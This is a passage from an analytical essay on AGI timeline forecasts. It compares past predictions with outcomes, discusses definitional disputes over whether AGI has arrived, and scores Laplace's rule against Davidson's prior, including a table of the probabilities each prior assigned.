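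METR's partly redacted report was the largest reason for the November change. The fastest version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of as much acceleration by that month as the report indicated. Changing a forecast after such an unexpected result is sensible, but a model that has just been badly wrong about the present is weak support for a precise date.

### Whether detailed forecasts have done better

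Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, even though superforecasters have strong records on geopolitical questions. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders somewhat overestimated it, and he thinks that what they predicted within six months took about six to 18 months. He agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on total output or employment.

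AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him, since only one of its five settled predictions came true. But the site selects bold, high-profile claims, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Such claims can be too optimistic even if the median survey answer is too cautious. The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%.

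These results are a reason to trust trends in test scores over a year or two. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because no forecast of its date has yet been checked against the outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that all had moved their AGI forecasts earlier in recent years, but none was especially reliable.

### Whether human-level AI already exists

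The dates above all assume that AGI is still to come. The February 2026 *Nature* article that Ord mentions argued that it is already here. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Benaich expect it very soon, which implies that it has not yet arrived. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor emphasises what current models lack, and told reporters that he was not surprised by their poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

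Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are sceptics, but their ten probabilities can be combined to give 24%, 4% or 0.4%, depending on the event being forecast. They gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the necessary algorithms by 2043, and a 40% chance that AI would then learn skills faster than people do. Together these give a 24% chance of something many people would call AGI, however expensive. Requiring it to cost less than $25 an hour multiplies this by 16% and leaves 3.8%, close to the 5% from Davidson's prior. Allowing for robots, chip production, regulation, wars and other obstacles lowers it to 0.4%.

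AGI does not seem to have arrived by Davidson's definition, because designing a useful test of AI systems is a cognitive task that METR's staff can do and the models could not. The definition allows some exceptions, but judging which work is worth doing is part of too many jobs to count as a small exception. Someone who instead defines AGI as broad competence at the level of an ordinary person could reasonably say that AGI has arrived.

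### Scoring the old estimates

Which prior predicted better depends on whether AGI has arrived. At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gave AGI an 8.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, while Davidson's central calendar-year case gave it 1.6%. If AGI has arrived, Laplace's rule gave that outcome about five times as much probability as Davidson's prior did. If it has not, Davidson's prior gave the outcome only 1.08 times as much probability as Laplace's rule did.

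A fair comparison should also include the earlier decades, when Laplace's rule repeatedly predicted success that did not happen. The table shows the probability each prior assigned in 1956 to each of the two possible outcomes.

| First-trial probability | AGI arrives between 2021 and 2026 | AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0.13% | 1.4% |
| 1/100 | 2.2% | 59% |
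| 1/300 | 1.3% | 81% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.5% | 93% |

Davidson's central prior fits the whole record better than Laplace's rule does, by a factor of about ten if AGI has arrived and nearly 60 if it has not. Laplace's rule therefore does worse whichever side of the dispute about definitions is right, but the dispute does affect the choice within Davidson's range. Arrival would favour 1/100 over 1/1,000 by about four to one, and continued failure favours 1/1,000 by 1.6 to one.

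Davidson had an advantage in this comparison because he chose his range in 2020, already knowing that 64 years of attempts to build AGI had failed. Only the six years since then test his prior, and they are too few to provide much evidence unless AGI has arrived.

### Who still uses these priors

These priors now play little part in the leading forecasts. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) keeps Davidson's report online but notes that some of it may be outdated. Davidson has since built a different kind of model, which Lifland and colleagues list among their methods. This model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own software research without needing more hardware.

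The older style of argument is now used mainly in disputes about who has the burden of proof, such as the one between Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander. Neither writer was trying to estimate a date from the prior alone.

Modelling groups still use Bayes' rule, but with a prior that contains a lot of information about AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues took the many futures their model had generated and kept those that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. The median date for a superhuman researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. When they also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because those futures had slower growth. Their prior came from a detailed model of AI research and made little use of the 70 years since 1956.
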